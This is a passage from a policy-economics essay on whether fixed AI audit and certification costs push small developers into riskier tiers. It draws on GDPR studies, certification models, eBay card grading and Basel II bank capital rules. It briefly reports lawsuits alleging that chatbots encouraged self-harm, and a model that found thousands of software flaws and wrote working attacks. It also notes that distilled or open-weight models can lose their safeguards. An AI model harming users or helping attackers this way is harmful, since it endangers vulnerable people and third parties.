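About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before the law, and 600,000 left in the quarter when enforcement began. Around a third of all apps left within three quarters, but they accounted for only about 3% of total use, as one would expect if a new cost removes the smallest products.

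The bigger loss was in apps that were never released. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%, and the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Developers mostly can't predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that deters half of all attempts also prevents nearly half of the successes.

Janßen and colleagues estimate that the smaller selection of apps would eventually cut the benefit consumers get from apps by 32% if developers cannot predict success at all, and by 17.5% if they can predict it slightly. Because a small change in this assumption almost halves the estimated loss, neither number deserves much confidence.

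The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. The researchers found that 42.1% of apps from EU developers left in the following year, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps from each of six countries outside the EU. They take this to mean that the law had effects worldwide.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), two Oxford computer scientists, argue in *Response* that Google instead removed many of the apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and in 2018 it began its first large clear-out of outdated apps. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day about two months before enforcement began. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number of apps in its store barely changed that spring.

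This is a serious problem for the claim about exits. Janßen and colleagues anticipate it by pointing out that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so those removals could also explain the pattern.

The evidence on entry is stronger. By Janßen and colleagues' count, the number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out can't be the cause. Some other change affecting both stores could still be responsible.

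Their survey of 650 German app developers is a smaller but more direct measure. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

### Concentration and investment after the GDPR

Websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular sites used two days before GDPR enforcement began, then repeated the scan 13 times up to December 2018.

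After a week, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. The cuts fell mostly on small vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google.

The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, but fell by 6% with Google and Facebook excluded.

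Opponents of regulation, including R Street, often quote the 17% rise in concentration but leave out that both vendor use and concentration had returned to their original levels by the end of 2018. Of the four largest kinds of vendor, only advertising, which regulators criticised most, was still more concentrated, by about 6%. Regulators had fined none of these websites or vendors by then, so websites may have stopped worrying about fines. Johnson and colleagues also caution that vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year, so it might have ended 2018 higher without the law.

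Johnson and colleagues also found that concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without a tool for managing consent notices, which suggests that websites rather than their visitors were choosing the big vendors. This casts doubt on the popular argument, made by R Street, that the GDPR's consent rules help companies like Google because people more readily agree to share data with a name they know.

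Venture investment also fell after GDPR enforcement began. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. Monthly deals in the EU fell 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals. The gap was widest in the first six months of enforcement.

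A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), adds a second comparison, between industries that rely heavily on data and industries that don't. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the other industries. Lead investors also tended to be closer to the companies they funded. This suggests that distance was part of the problem, since faraway investors found it harder to judge how a company would fare under an unfamiliar law. A clear rule could make that easier to judge even if it didn't make compliance cheaper.

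### Which GDPR costs were fixed

Some of the costs were fixed. The German developers mentioned paying for data protection officers and legal advice, which cost much the same however many users an app has. Rewriting a privacy policy is a cost per app. The maximum fine is also partly fixed, because any company with less than €500 million in revenue faces the same €20 million ceiling.

Other costs grew with the size of the business. Of the developers who earned advertising revenue, 38% said it had fallen, and this loss is larger for an app with more users. Vendors lost sales because websites dropped them, regardless of how much they had spent on their own compliance.

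*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, estimates another variable cost. Compared with similar American firms, EU firms cut data storage by 26% and data processing by 15%, as if the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive. Because data is a small part of most firms' spending, total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. R Street credits MIT researchers with finding that the GDPR works like a 25% tax on smaller companies, but reading that as a tax on the whole business would overstate the cost by a factor of 40 or more.

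Compliance costs rose with firm size, from $1.7 million for small and midsize firms to as much as $70 million for large ones, according to surveys cited by MIT Sloan. That is up to 41 times as much, but a large company can easily have a thousand times the revenue of a small one.

The GDPR raised F, lowered m and took away some firms' sales at the same time. No study separates these three effects, so the 47% fall in new apps doesn't estimate the effect of an AI audit, which mainly raises F and doesn't stop a developer from using data or selling advertising.

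### Does the argument apply to AI developers?

ACT, The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small and midsize technology firms. In the EU and the UK, 58% of those developing AI products said that regulation had delayed a launch, and more than a third said they had removed or downgraded features to comply.

Among the European developers, 58% reported delays caused by regulation, but so did 44% of the American developers. The 14-percentage-point gap is therefore a better measure of Europe's extra burden than the 58%.

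The association estimated its headline loss of $109,000 to $375,000 a year per European firm by multiplying survey answers by assumptions, such as that firms which lost clients lost 5% to 10% of their revenue. Most of the total is savings that firms supposedly missed because new AI models reached them late. Exempting small firms from compliance would not reduce that part of the loss, because others caused the delay.

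For frontier developers, the percentage increase in break-even revenue is much smaller than in the certification example, because K is much larger. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending floor spends about $333 million a year on AI. If its margin is 50%, it breaks even at $667 million in revenue without the rule and at $669 million with a $1 million yearly audit. Even a $10 million yearly audit would raise break-even revenue by only 3%.

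The cost of a single training run supports the same conclusion. If a rented chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs roughly $110 million. A $1 million audit would add about 1% to that. Newer chips do more work per dollar, which makes the audit a larger share of the cost, but it would add less than 4% even if the run cost a quarter as much.

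Developers that copy the leaders are a harder case. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the cost of training doesn't keep competitors out, because a company can match the best model about six months later for a fraction of the price. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported spending $294,000 to train one of its models. A $1 million audit would cost more than three times that. DeepSeek's figure excludes its research and the earlier model it built on, so the true ratio is much lower, but F clearly matters more to a follower than to a leader.

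American laws mostly avoid the problem for now, because a model trained that cheaply uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. A law with a lower compute threshold and no revenue or spending test would start to cover these followers, which keep the leaders' prices down.

New developers have also continued to enter the market. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the past three years, the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight, and the group includes both newcomers and big technology companies. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

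This is good evidence against the claim that regulation has already closed the market, but it is weak evidence about the effect of audits, because California's law took effect only in January 2026 and Illinois's audit duty doesn't begin until 2028. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, and it blames the cost of chips, data and skilled staff, along with the advantages of companies that also own cloud services. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, so a few million dollars of audits seems unlikely to be the main barrier to catching up with them.

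The argument is strongest for small companies that build products on other developers' models and fall into the EU's high-risk class. By Renda and colleagues' figures, a quality management system costs €136,000 to €181,000 a year, averaged over the first three years. For a company with €1 million in other fixed costs and a constant margin, that raises break-even revenue by 14% to 18%. At a 10% margin, break-even revenue rises from €10 million to between €11.4 million and €11.8 million. This increase is much smaller than in the certification example, but it is about 50 times the proportional increase that a $1 million audit causes for a developer at the FRONTIER Act's spending floor.

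## When developers sort by size into safer and riskier tiers

A company in the EU's high-risk class has to pay the fixed cost of compliance or leave the market. Under a voluntary scheme, like the one California's SB 813 proposed, a company can also keep operating without a certificate. Certified and uncertified developers can then be in the same market, and a developer's tier can depend on its size.

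Let m0 be a developer's margin in the lower tier, without a certificate, and m1 its margin in the upper tier, with one. Its yearly profit is m0s − K if it stays out and m1s − K − F if it certifies. It pays K either way, so K drops out of the comparison, and certifying is the better choice if (m1 − m0)s is at least F. Dividing by the difference in margins gives the sorting cutoff:

s ≥ F/(m1 − m0)

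In the certification example, K is $1 million, F is $2 million a year, and the margin is 10% without a certificate and 12% with one. The certificate adds two cents of margin per dollar of sales, so a developer needs $100 million in sales to recover the $2 million. If F is $5 million, it needs $250 million. A developer can still enter the lower tier at $10 million in sales, the break-even scale with no rule. So when F is $2 million, developers with sales between $10 million and $100 million sell without a certificate, and larger ones certify.

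Many of the uncertified developers could afford to certify. A certified developer breaks even at a scale of $25 million, so developers between $25 million and $100 million would make a profit in either tier. They stay in the lower tier because they earn more there.

If the law makes certification mandatory, the lower tier disappears, because developers between $10 million and $25 million leave the market and the rest certify. This assumes margins still rise to 12%. But a certificate doesn't help a seller stand out if every seller has one, so part of the premium may vanish, and then more developers would leave.

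The cutoff is very sensitive to the gap between the two margins. With F at $2 million, a gap of one percentage point puts the cutoff at $200 million, and a gap of four points puts it at $50 million. Hardly anyone sells AI safety certificates yet, so nobody knows how big the gap would be. If F is below $200,000 in this example, developers don't sort at all, because the cutoff falls below the $10 million that a developer needs to enter, and every developer that survives certifies.

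### Three developers under two rules

Take three developers with revenue of $20 million, $60 million and $400 million, and keep F at $2 million.

| Revenue | Profit without a certificate | Profit with a certificate | If certification is voluntary | If it is mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | −$0.6 million | Stays uncertified | Leaves |
| $60 million | $5 million | $4.2 million | Stays uncertified | Certifies |
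| $400 million | $39 million | $45 million | Certifies | Certifies |

The mandate costs the largest developer nothing, because it would have certified anyway. The $60 million developer loses $0.8 million a year, and the $20 million developer closes.

Whether the mandate is worth this depends on how much harm each developer causes. Suppose that certification halves a developer's harm, and that the three would together cause $4.8 million of harm a year if none certified. These amounts are invented, so only the comparisons matter. In one version, each uncertified developer causes one cent of harm per dollar of revenue. In the other, a small firm's model is as dangerous as a large one's, so each uncertified developer causes $1.6 million of harm a year.

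| Yearly harm | Proportional to revenue, voluntary | Proportional to revenue, mandatory | Equal per developer, voluntary | Equal per developer, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million developer | $0.2 million | None | $1.6 million | None |
| $60 million developer | $0.6 million | $0.3 million | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |
| $400 million developer | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
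| Total | $2.8 million | $2.3 million | $4.0 million | $1.6 million |

When harm is proportional to revenue, voluntary certification cuts total harm by 42%, because the one developer that certifies has most of the customers. The lower tier causes 29% of the remaining harm. When harm is equal per developer, voluntary certification cuts the total by only 17%, and the lower tier causes 80% of the remaining harm. Making certification mandatory prevents another $0.5 million of harm in the proportional case and $2.4 million in the equal case.

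The mandate's benefit in the proportional case is slightly overstated, since the closed developer's customers will probably buy from someone else. If they all move to the two certified developers, harm rises by $0.1 million. In the equal case, $1.6 million of the $2.4 million benefit comes from closing the smallest company, which is a good reason for a mandate only if that company's model was as dangerous as the largest developer's.

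The number of small developers also matters much more if harm is equal per developer. Nine more uncertified developers with $20 million each in revenue would then add $14.4 million of harm, compared with $1.8 million if harm follows revenue.

### What has to be true for developers to sort by size

Small developers end up in the riskier tier and large ones in the safer tier only if developers can choose their tier, the compliance cost is fixed, the benefit of certifying grows with a developer's size, and the certificate reflects actual safety.

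Where the law assigns tiers, as the American state laws do, a developer doesn't choose its tier by comparing margins. Large developers still have heavier duties than small ones, but legislators set the dividing line, and a developer near it may change its size to stay below it.

If the cost of certifying were proportional to revenue, a developer's size would not affect whether it certified. In the example, the certificate adds two percentage points of margin, so every developer would certify at a fee of 1% of sales and none would at 3%. If the cost has a fixed part F and a part proportional to revenue at rate t, the revenue cutoff becomes F/(m1 − m0 − t). Adding a charge of 1% of sales to a $2 million fixed fee therefore raises the cutoff from $100 million to $200 million.

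Some compliance costs grow with a model's capability, which makes the sorting worse. Suppose certifying costs $2 million for a developer with an ordinary model and $5 million for one whose model could help someone build a weapon. Their revenue cutoffs for certifying are then $100 million and $250 million. Of two developers with $150 million in revenue, the one with the ordinary model certifies and the one with the dangerous model doesn't.

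The benefit of certifying may not grow with scale either. If a certificate puts a developer on a government's list of approved suppliers, and this adds the same profit for every company, then either all of them certify or none do. Small developers may even gain more than large ones, because customers may already trust a famous company. Suppose a certificate adds 12 percentage points to the margin of an unknown developer with $20 million in revenue, and 0.3 points to that of a famous one with $400 million. It is then worth $2.4 million to the small developer and $1.2 million to the large one, so if F is $2 million, only the small one certifies.

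The cutoff formula has no term for safety, so developers will sort by size even if certification doesn't make their models any safer. Large developers will still pay for the certificate and collect the higher margin. Banking gives a reason to worry about this, because international capital rules let large banks that paid to use their own risk models hold less capital.

How informative a certificate is depends on who checks the work. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models firms, such as radiology groups, that promise to pay damages if their work fails, with an insurer covering part of the promise. The range of jobs over which this promise separates competent firms from imitators grows with the firm's own capital plus the share of the insurer's capacity that inspection backs up. For a firm with $2 million of its own and an insurer with $10 million of capacity, the effective backing is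 $7 million if inspection reveals the truth half the time, ignoring the insurer's markup. If the insurer never inspects, the backing is $2 million, however much cover the firm buys. Bauer works at a compliance consultancy, and the model doesn't concern AI developers, but the logic seems to apply to any AI safety certificate that rests on insurance.

### When buyers can't read the certificate

A developer gains nothing from even an honest certificate if buyers don't understand it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) analyzes this case. A credence good is one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a medical diagnosis or many chatbot answers.

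In their model, two initially identical firms each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality AI model. The high-quality one makes fewer errors, but it is slower, costs more to run, and requires a fixed investment. Its seller can also buy certification. The certificate is always truthful, but only some users can interpret it, and the firm must spend more to increase that share. The other users choose on price and speed.

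An example with invented numbers shows how the better model can fail to reach the market. Suppose it saves the average user $10 in errors and costs $2 more to run, and that users would pay $1 to avoid the extra waiting. It is worth $7 more per user than the low-quality model. If only 30% of users understand the certificate, the average user values the fewer errors at $3, or $2 after subtracting $1 for the waiting. That $2 just covers the extra running cost and leaves nothing to pay for the investment. Neither firm builds the better model, however small the investment is, unless the firm can cheaply raise the share of users who understand the certificate.

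If 60% of users understand the certificate, the average user will pay $5 more for a model that costs $2 more to run. Suppose users also differ by up to $5 in how much they prefer one firm's product for other reasons, such as the interface. In a market of a million users, the paper's formulas imply that a firm would invest up to $1.1 million in the better model. The investment would be worthwhile for society up to about $4.15 million, because users who can't read the certificate also benefit from fewer errors. If it costs between those amounts, both firms sell the low-quality model, although society would be better off if one of them sold the better one. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

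Economists call it pooling when every firm makes the same choice. Here both firms pool in the lower tier, and there is no safer tier for anyone to join. A minimum standard would force both firms to offer the better model, but both would have to make the investment. In this example, the standard is worthwhile only if the investment costs less than $3.5 million per firm.

Because the two firms start out identical, the model can't show large firms choosing safety and small ones avoiding it. But the amount a firm will invest grows with the number of users in the market. With 60% understanding and ten million users, a firm would invest up to $11 million. A safer tier is therefore more likely to appear in a large market than in a small one.

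The trap is probably worse for catastrophic risks. In the economic model, the buyer suffers from the errors, but if an AI model helps someone attack a third party, even a buyer who understands the certificate perfectly has little reason to pay extra for it.

### A fixed fee that splits a market: trading cards

Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms in a single online market*, analysed 960,029 fixed-price eBay listings for Pokémon trading cards from June to December 2025. A seller can pay a nearly fixed fee to have a grading company, Professional Sports Authenticator, inspect a card and score its condition out of ten. The seller can also describe the condition in the listing for free, or make no claim. Sellers used the company's certificate in 3.8% of listings, described the condition themselves in 33.3%, and made no claim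 in the rest.

Their model has a cutoff of the same form as the one for AI developers. Suppose a card in good condition is worth V, and buyers will pay only a fraction p of that for a card with no claim. A certificate raises the price by (1 − p)V, so certifying beats making no claim if V is more than the fee divided by (1 − p). If the fee is $21 and buyers pay 30% of full value for a card with no claim, the cutoff is $30.

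The listings fit this pattern. Sellers were more likely to certify valuable cards and to grade cheap ones themselves. Kido and Ohtsubo also drew the line at which certified and self-graded listings are equally dense. For a seller with an average reputation, the line falls at just under $5 for an ungraded copy of the card. The fee splits the market imperfectly, since about 75% of certified listings are above the line, but so are 21.5% of self-graded ones.

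The fee separates cards by price, so one person can certify an expensive card and sell a cheap one without a certificate. Under a scheme that certifies individual models, an AI developer could likewise certify its best-selling product and leave the others uncertified. A large developer could then have products in both tiers.

Sellers with better feedback were less likely to buy a certificate, which complicates the theory of sorting by size. Each extra point on the study's reputation score raised the price at the dividing line by 27%. In the model, a seller with a good reputation to lose can make a believable claim for free. A famous AI developer may rely on its name in the same way, while a start-up that needs a certificate more has less revenue to spread the fee over. The model also suggests that newcomers can use certificates to build a reputation, but the study couldn't test this because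 it didn't follow sellers over time.

Cards are an easier case than AI in several ways. The grading fee is close enough to fixed for the approximation to work, though graders charge more for expensive cards. The grader holds the card and scores it on a scale that collectors know, and in the model a bad card never passes. An AI auditor mostly checks whether a company followed its own plan, and few customers could say what a good plan looks like.

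### Does a developer's size track its risk?

The two harm cases in the three-developer example correspond to different kinds of risk. Everyday harms, such as bad advice, grow with the number of people who use a product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google both face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. A company with hundreds of millions of users would probably face more such cases than one with a few thousand, so revenue is a reasonable guide to the risk of everyday harms.

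Revenue is a poor guide to the harm that one malicious user can do. The same report describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The developer's income from such a run is unrelated to the damage an attacker could cause. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident, which resembles the equal-harm case, but it exempts developers with little revenue from most of its duties. Its spending test is easier to defend, because spending buys the computing power that makes models capable.

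At any given time, the most capable models come from companies that can afford enormous training runs, so developer size and danger go together at the frontier. Three developments weaken this link.

Training methods become more efficient, so the same capability takes less computing each year. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require government approval for frontier models, reported that progress in algorithms had roughly kept pace with training compute, which was growing more than fourfold a year. If methods improve fourfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 2.5 × 10^25 in a year and 6 × 10^24 in two years. A company with a sixteenth of the computing budget could then reach that capability while staying below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

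Distillation means training a small model on a large one's outputs. The small model's developer can obtain some of the large one's abilities without paying for the research behind them. The small model may not acquire the large one's safeguards, because its developer decides which outputs to train on and what to do afterwards.

Revenue doesn't track use for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can give away a model that millions of people run on their own computers and earn nothing from it, so the company looks tiny by the measure s. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model.

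Small developers still tend to get dangerous capabilities later than large ones. Goldstein and Salib estimated that a company can match the best model after about six months, and defenders can use that time to fix the software flaws or other weaknesses that the first model exposed. A follower's model is therefore usually less dangerous at release than the leader's was, though many more people may have it. Nobody seems to have measured how well revenue predicts the danger of a developer's models, so a law that uses revenue as its threshold relies on a guess.

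A compute threshold can also make the opposite mistake, requiring the developer of a large, harmless model to pay for a certificate it doesn't need. *Certified Safe* lists the possibility that its own threshold would fail to filter out safe models as one of the five main obstacles to its proposal.

### Do AI developers sort this way in practice?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the nearest thing to a voluntary upper tier now in operation. By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the full code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They range from Amazon, Google and Microsoft to small companies such as the French start-up Pleias. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI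 Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed either.

Meta's refusal doesn't look like sorting by size, because Meta could easily pay for the paperwork and cost is very unlikely to be the reason. The theory is also of little use for developers this large. A developer with $5 billion in revenue needs only a tenth of a percentage point of extra margin to pay for a $5 million review, so almost any advantage would be enough.

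The small signatories aren't good evidence against sorting either. The safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk, so most small signatories took on only the transparency and copyright commitments. The AI Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign. F is therefore only the extra cost of complying through the code rather than another way, and it may be negative for a small firm that can use the code's ready-made documentation form. The European Commission offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty, though legal certainty wasn't worth much until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these developers.

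For its summer safety index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine developers on 37 indicators. Scores run from 0 to 4.3 (an A+).

| Developer | Score | Answered the index's survey? | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Signed (Google) |
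| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Not signed |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | Not on the list |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | Not on the list |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | Not on the list |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | Signed |

Mistral and DeepSeek, at the bottom of the table, are much smaller companies than Google or Meta, which could be evidence of sorting by size. The reviewers also urged Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have.

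The rest of the table does not sort well by size. Meta and Alibaba each had far more revenue in 2025 than Anthropic or OpenAI, but Meta scored half as much as Anthropic and Alibaba a third as much. Alibaba has no published framework either. Rankings also change faster than company size. The same three companies already led by a wide margin in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), but between the two editions Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

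Several things other than size could explain the scores. The five developers that answered the survey also have the five highest scores, partly because answering counts as one of the indicators and gives reviewers more to credit. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, and the index attributes their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment. Law may also explain who has a framework. California now requires one from large frontier developers, and several companies published or updated theirs as American and European deadlines approached. This is evidence that assigned tiers change behaviour, but it doesn't show that large developers choose safety on their own.

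The two sources also disagree. Mistral signed the whole code and came last in the index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. So the signature, the index, or both are weak guides to a developer's safety practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use, since they combine technical testing with governance and transparency. Even the leaders may not form a reliably safer tier. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits.

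Nine companies would be too few to settle the question even if the scores were perfect. The index also covers only well-known developers of general-purpose models, so it leaves out the thousands of small firms that build products on other companies' models. Those are the firms for which a $2 million certificate would be a hard decision.

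## What happened when banks could choose their safety tier

Banking offers a much bigger test of whether large firms pick the safer tier. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which the UK put into force in January 2008, a bank could use a standard formula for its main safety requirement or pay to get its own method approved. Economists had predicted which banks would choose each option, and researchers could later check those predictions against millions of loans.

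### Bank capital and the two routes

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it never has to pay back, mostly money from shareholders and past profits. If a bank lends £100 using £92 from depositors and £8 of capital, it can lose up to £8 on its loans and still repay every depositor. A bank with less capital can absorb smaller losses, so regulators set a minimum. Banks would rather hold less, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do.

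The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of national regulators, sets minimum capital at 8% of a bank's loans, after multiplying each loan by a risk weight. A £100 loan with a 50% weight counts as £50, so it needs £4 of capital. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, gave every home mortgage a 50% weight, however safe the borrower.

Basel II, agreed in 2004, created two tiers. Under the standard route, regulators set the risk weights. Under the "internal ratings based" route, the weights depend on the bank's own estimates of how likely its borrowers are to default. *Barriers to entry and expansion* (2015), a working paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives the average weights on both routes, which translate into these amounts of capital for each £100 lent.

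| Loan | Standard route | Bank's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage for less than half the home's value | £2.80 | £0.26 |
| Mortgage for 70–80% of the home's value | £2.80 | £1.02 |
| Mortgage for 90–100% of the home's value | £3.44 | £2.51 |
| UK credit card balance | £6.00 | £8.56 |
| Commercial property loan | £8.00 | £10.00 |

The own-model route requires much less capital for the safest loans and more for some risky ones. Small banks complained about the gap on safe loans. Metro Bank (2016), a new British bank, said that the large incumbents could hold as little as a tenth of the capital for the same loans. The table supports that figure for the safest mortgages, but for a typical buyer borrowing 75% of the price, the capital requirements differ by a factor of just under three.

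The CMA reports that before a bank could be approved, it had to have used advanced risk models for at least three years and to have two to five years of lending data for the type of loan. It also needed the staff and systems to maintain the models. Most of the cost of approval is fixed, so the sorting cutoff from the last section applies. If capital costs a bank eight percentage points a year more than deposits, approval saves 14p a year on each £100 mortgage in the table's second row. If approval costs £5 million a year, the bank needs about £3.5 billion of these mortgages to break even.

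### Safe borrowers go one way and risky borrowers the other

Before the rules took effect, Repullo and Suarez (2003; journal version 2004) worked out how this would affect business lending in *Loan Pricing under Basel Capital Requirements*. They assume perfect competition, so the interest rate on a loan just covers its cost, including the cost of the capital behind it.

A bank with an approved model needs less capital than a standard-route bank to lend to a safe firm and more to lend to a risky one, so it can offer safe firms a lower rate and charges risky firms a higher one. Safe firms therefore borrow from banks with approved models, and risky firms borrow from standard-route banks. With the numbers above, a bank with an approved model can charge 14p less than a standard-route bank on the £100 mortgage but has to charge 16p more on the £100 commercial property loan.

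In this argument, the same loans end up at different banks, with the risky ones concentrated in banks that never had to prove they could measure risk. This happens even though no borrower becomes riskier and no bank behaves recklessly.

### How competition can push small banks towards risk

*Bank Size and Risk-Taking under Basel II* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2006) reaches a more worrying result. In its model, letting banks choose between routes can create new risk. One large bank competes for depositors with many small banks, which are each in their own town and don't compete with one another. Each bank can make a safe loan or a risky one, and depositors can't see which it picks.

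This example uses invented numbers and ignores capital to show why a bank might be tempted to take risks. A safe loan of $100 returns $120 for certain. A risky one returns $122 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, or $109.80 on average, so it is the worse investment. But the bank's owners keep what is left after paying depositors, and they don't have to cover any shortfall. If the bank owes depositors $101, the owners make $19 from the safe loan and an average of $18.90 from the risky one. If it owes $105, they make $15 from the safe loan and an average of $15.30 from the risky one. They switch to the risky loan once the bank owes more than $102.

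Depositors in the model can infer that a bank offering more than $102 will take risks, so they demand extra for the one-in-ten chance of losing everything. To give them $105 on average, the bank has to promise about $116.70. It then earns an average of $4.80 per $100, compared with $18 if it stays safe and offers $102, so it will make the riskier offer only to win many more customers.

Now suppose the large bank gets its own model approved. Its safe loans need less capital, so it can afford to pay depositors more. Its risky loans need more capital than before, so it can also raise its rate further before it would prefer risky loans to safe ones. Suppose it raises its offer from $102 to $103, and each extra dollar a bank offers brings in $10 million of deposits from its rival.

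| Large bank's offer per $100 | Small bank stays safe and pays $102 | Small bank takes risks and pays $105 on average |
|---|---|---|
| $102 | $20 million of deposits, $3.6 million profit | $50 million of deposits, $2.4 million profit |
| $103 | $10 million of deposits, $1.8 million profit | $40 million of deposits, $1.92 million profit |

After the approval, the small bank switches from preferring safety to preferring risk, although the rules that apply to it have not changed. Its deposits also double, and it invests all of them in the worse loan.

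Total risk rises in the model whenever this happens, because the large bank was already safe and can't offset it. It happens only if approval is expensive enough to deter small banks but not the large one, and competition for deposits is already fierce enough that the small banks are close to switching. The second condition is less restrictive than it looks. If regulators had set the standard requirement just high enough to keep small banks safe, which is the cheapest way to do it, any cheaper option that only the large bank can use will make the small banks switch.

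The problem comes from letting banks choose, not from the risk models. Hakenes and Schnabel find that when every bank must use its own risk model, fewer banks take risks than under the standard formula, and small banks may even gain. This holds only if the approval cost is modest, since a high cost forces some banks to close. The large bank does better when its rivals are deterred, so it has a reason to lobby for complicated rules, much like companies that raise their rivals' costs.

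The result is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The model has only two kinds of loan, and Hakenes and Schnabel acknowledge that if banks could adjust their risk gradually, the large bank might become safer while the small ones became riskier, so total risk could rise or fall. The result also depends on capital being expensive and on owners not having to cover all of a bank's losses.

### The test on UK mortgages

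Benetton, Eckley and colleagues (2017), in *Specialisation in mortgage risk under Basel II*, tested part of this with about 7 million British mortgages issued between 2005 and 2015. Of the 93 lenders in their data, 19 used their own models for at least part of the period, including the six largest. Size mostly determined which lenders applied to do so, as the cutoff formula predicts.

The new rules took effect during a financial crisis, so comparing prices before and after 2008 would mix the effects of the two. Benetton and colleagues therefore compared price changes at own-model and standard-route lenders, both for mortgages of up to 75% of the home's value and for larger ones. Suppose own-model lenders cut rates on the smaller, safer mortgages by 1.50 percentage points and standard-route lenders cut them by 1.10, a gap of 0.40, while the cuts on larger mortgages were 1.00 and 0.92, a gap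 of 0.08. The estimated effect is the difference between the gaps, 0.32 percentage points. Anything that affected one group of lenders equally across all its mortgages, such as higher funding costs, cancels out.

Those cuts are invented, but 0.32 points is the real estimate. Own-model lenders also increased the share of safer mortgages in their lending by about 12 percentage points relative to the other lenders. On one day in November 2016, the cheapest two-year fixed mortgage for half a home's value cost only 0.2 points less than the tenth cheapest, so a small lender with a 0.3-point disadvantage would struggle to appear near the top of a comparison table.

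The crisis could still explain the result if it made own-model lenders retreat to safe borrowers for other reasons. Benetton and colleagues checked whether lenders that entered the crisis with thin capital, or whose funding costs rose most, changed their prices in the same way. Neither factor explained the gap. The published version, *Capital requirements and mortgage pricing* (2021), kept the main estimates and added that lowering the capital requirement for a mortgage by one percentage point cut its interest rate by 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points. Most of that effect came from lenders with little spare capital.

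This is good evidence for the sorting that Repullo and Suarez predicted. It is weaker evidence for Hakenes and Schnabel, in whose model banks compete for deposits and serve separate groups of borrowers, while the British lenders were competing for the same mortgages. The study doesn't show that total risk in the market rose. Riskier mortgages became concentrated in smaller lenders, which probably made an average lender more likely to fail and the largest lenders less likely to. A regulator that worries mainly about the collapse of a very large lender might accept that tradeoff.

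Some small lenders moved into riskier or more unusual business. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Strategic Review of Retail Banking Business* describes smaller banks and building societies that left the mortgage market as competition grew, and others that moved into more unusual lending in search of better returns. But the big banks also had cheaper funding and economies of scale, so the capital rules don't fully explain these moves.

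### Was the upper tier safer?

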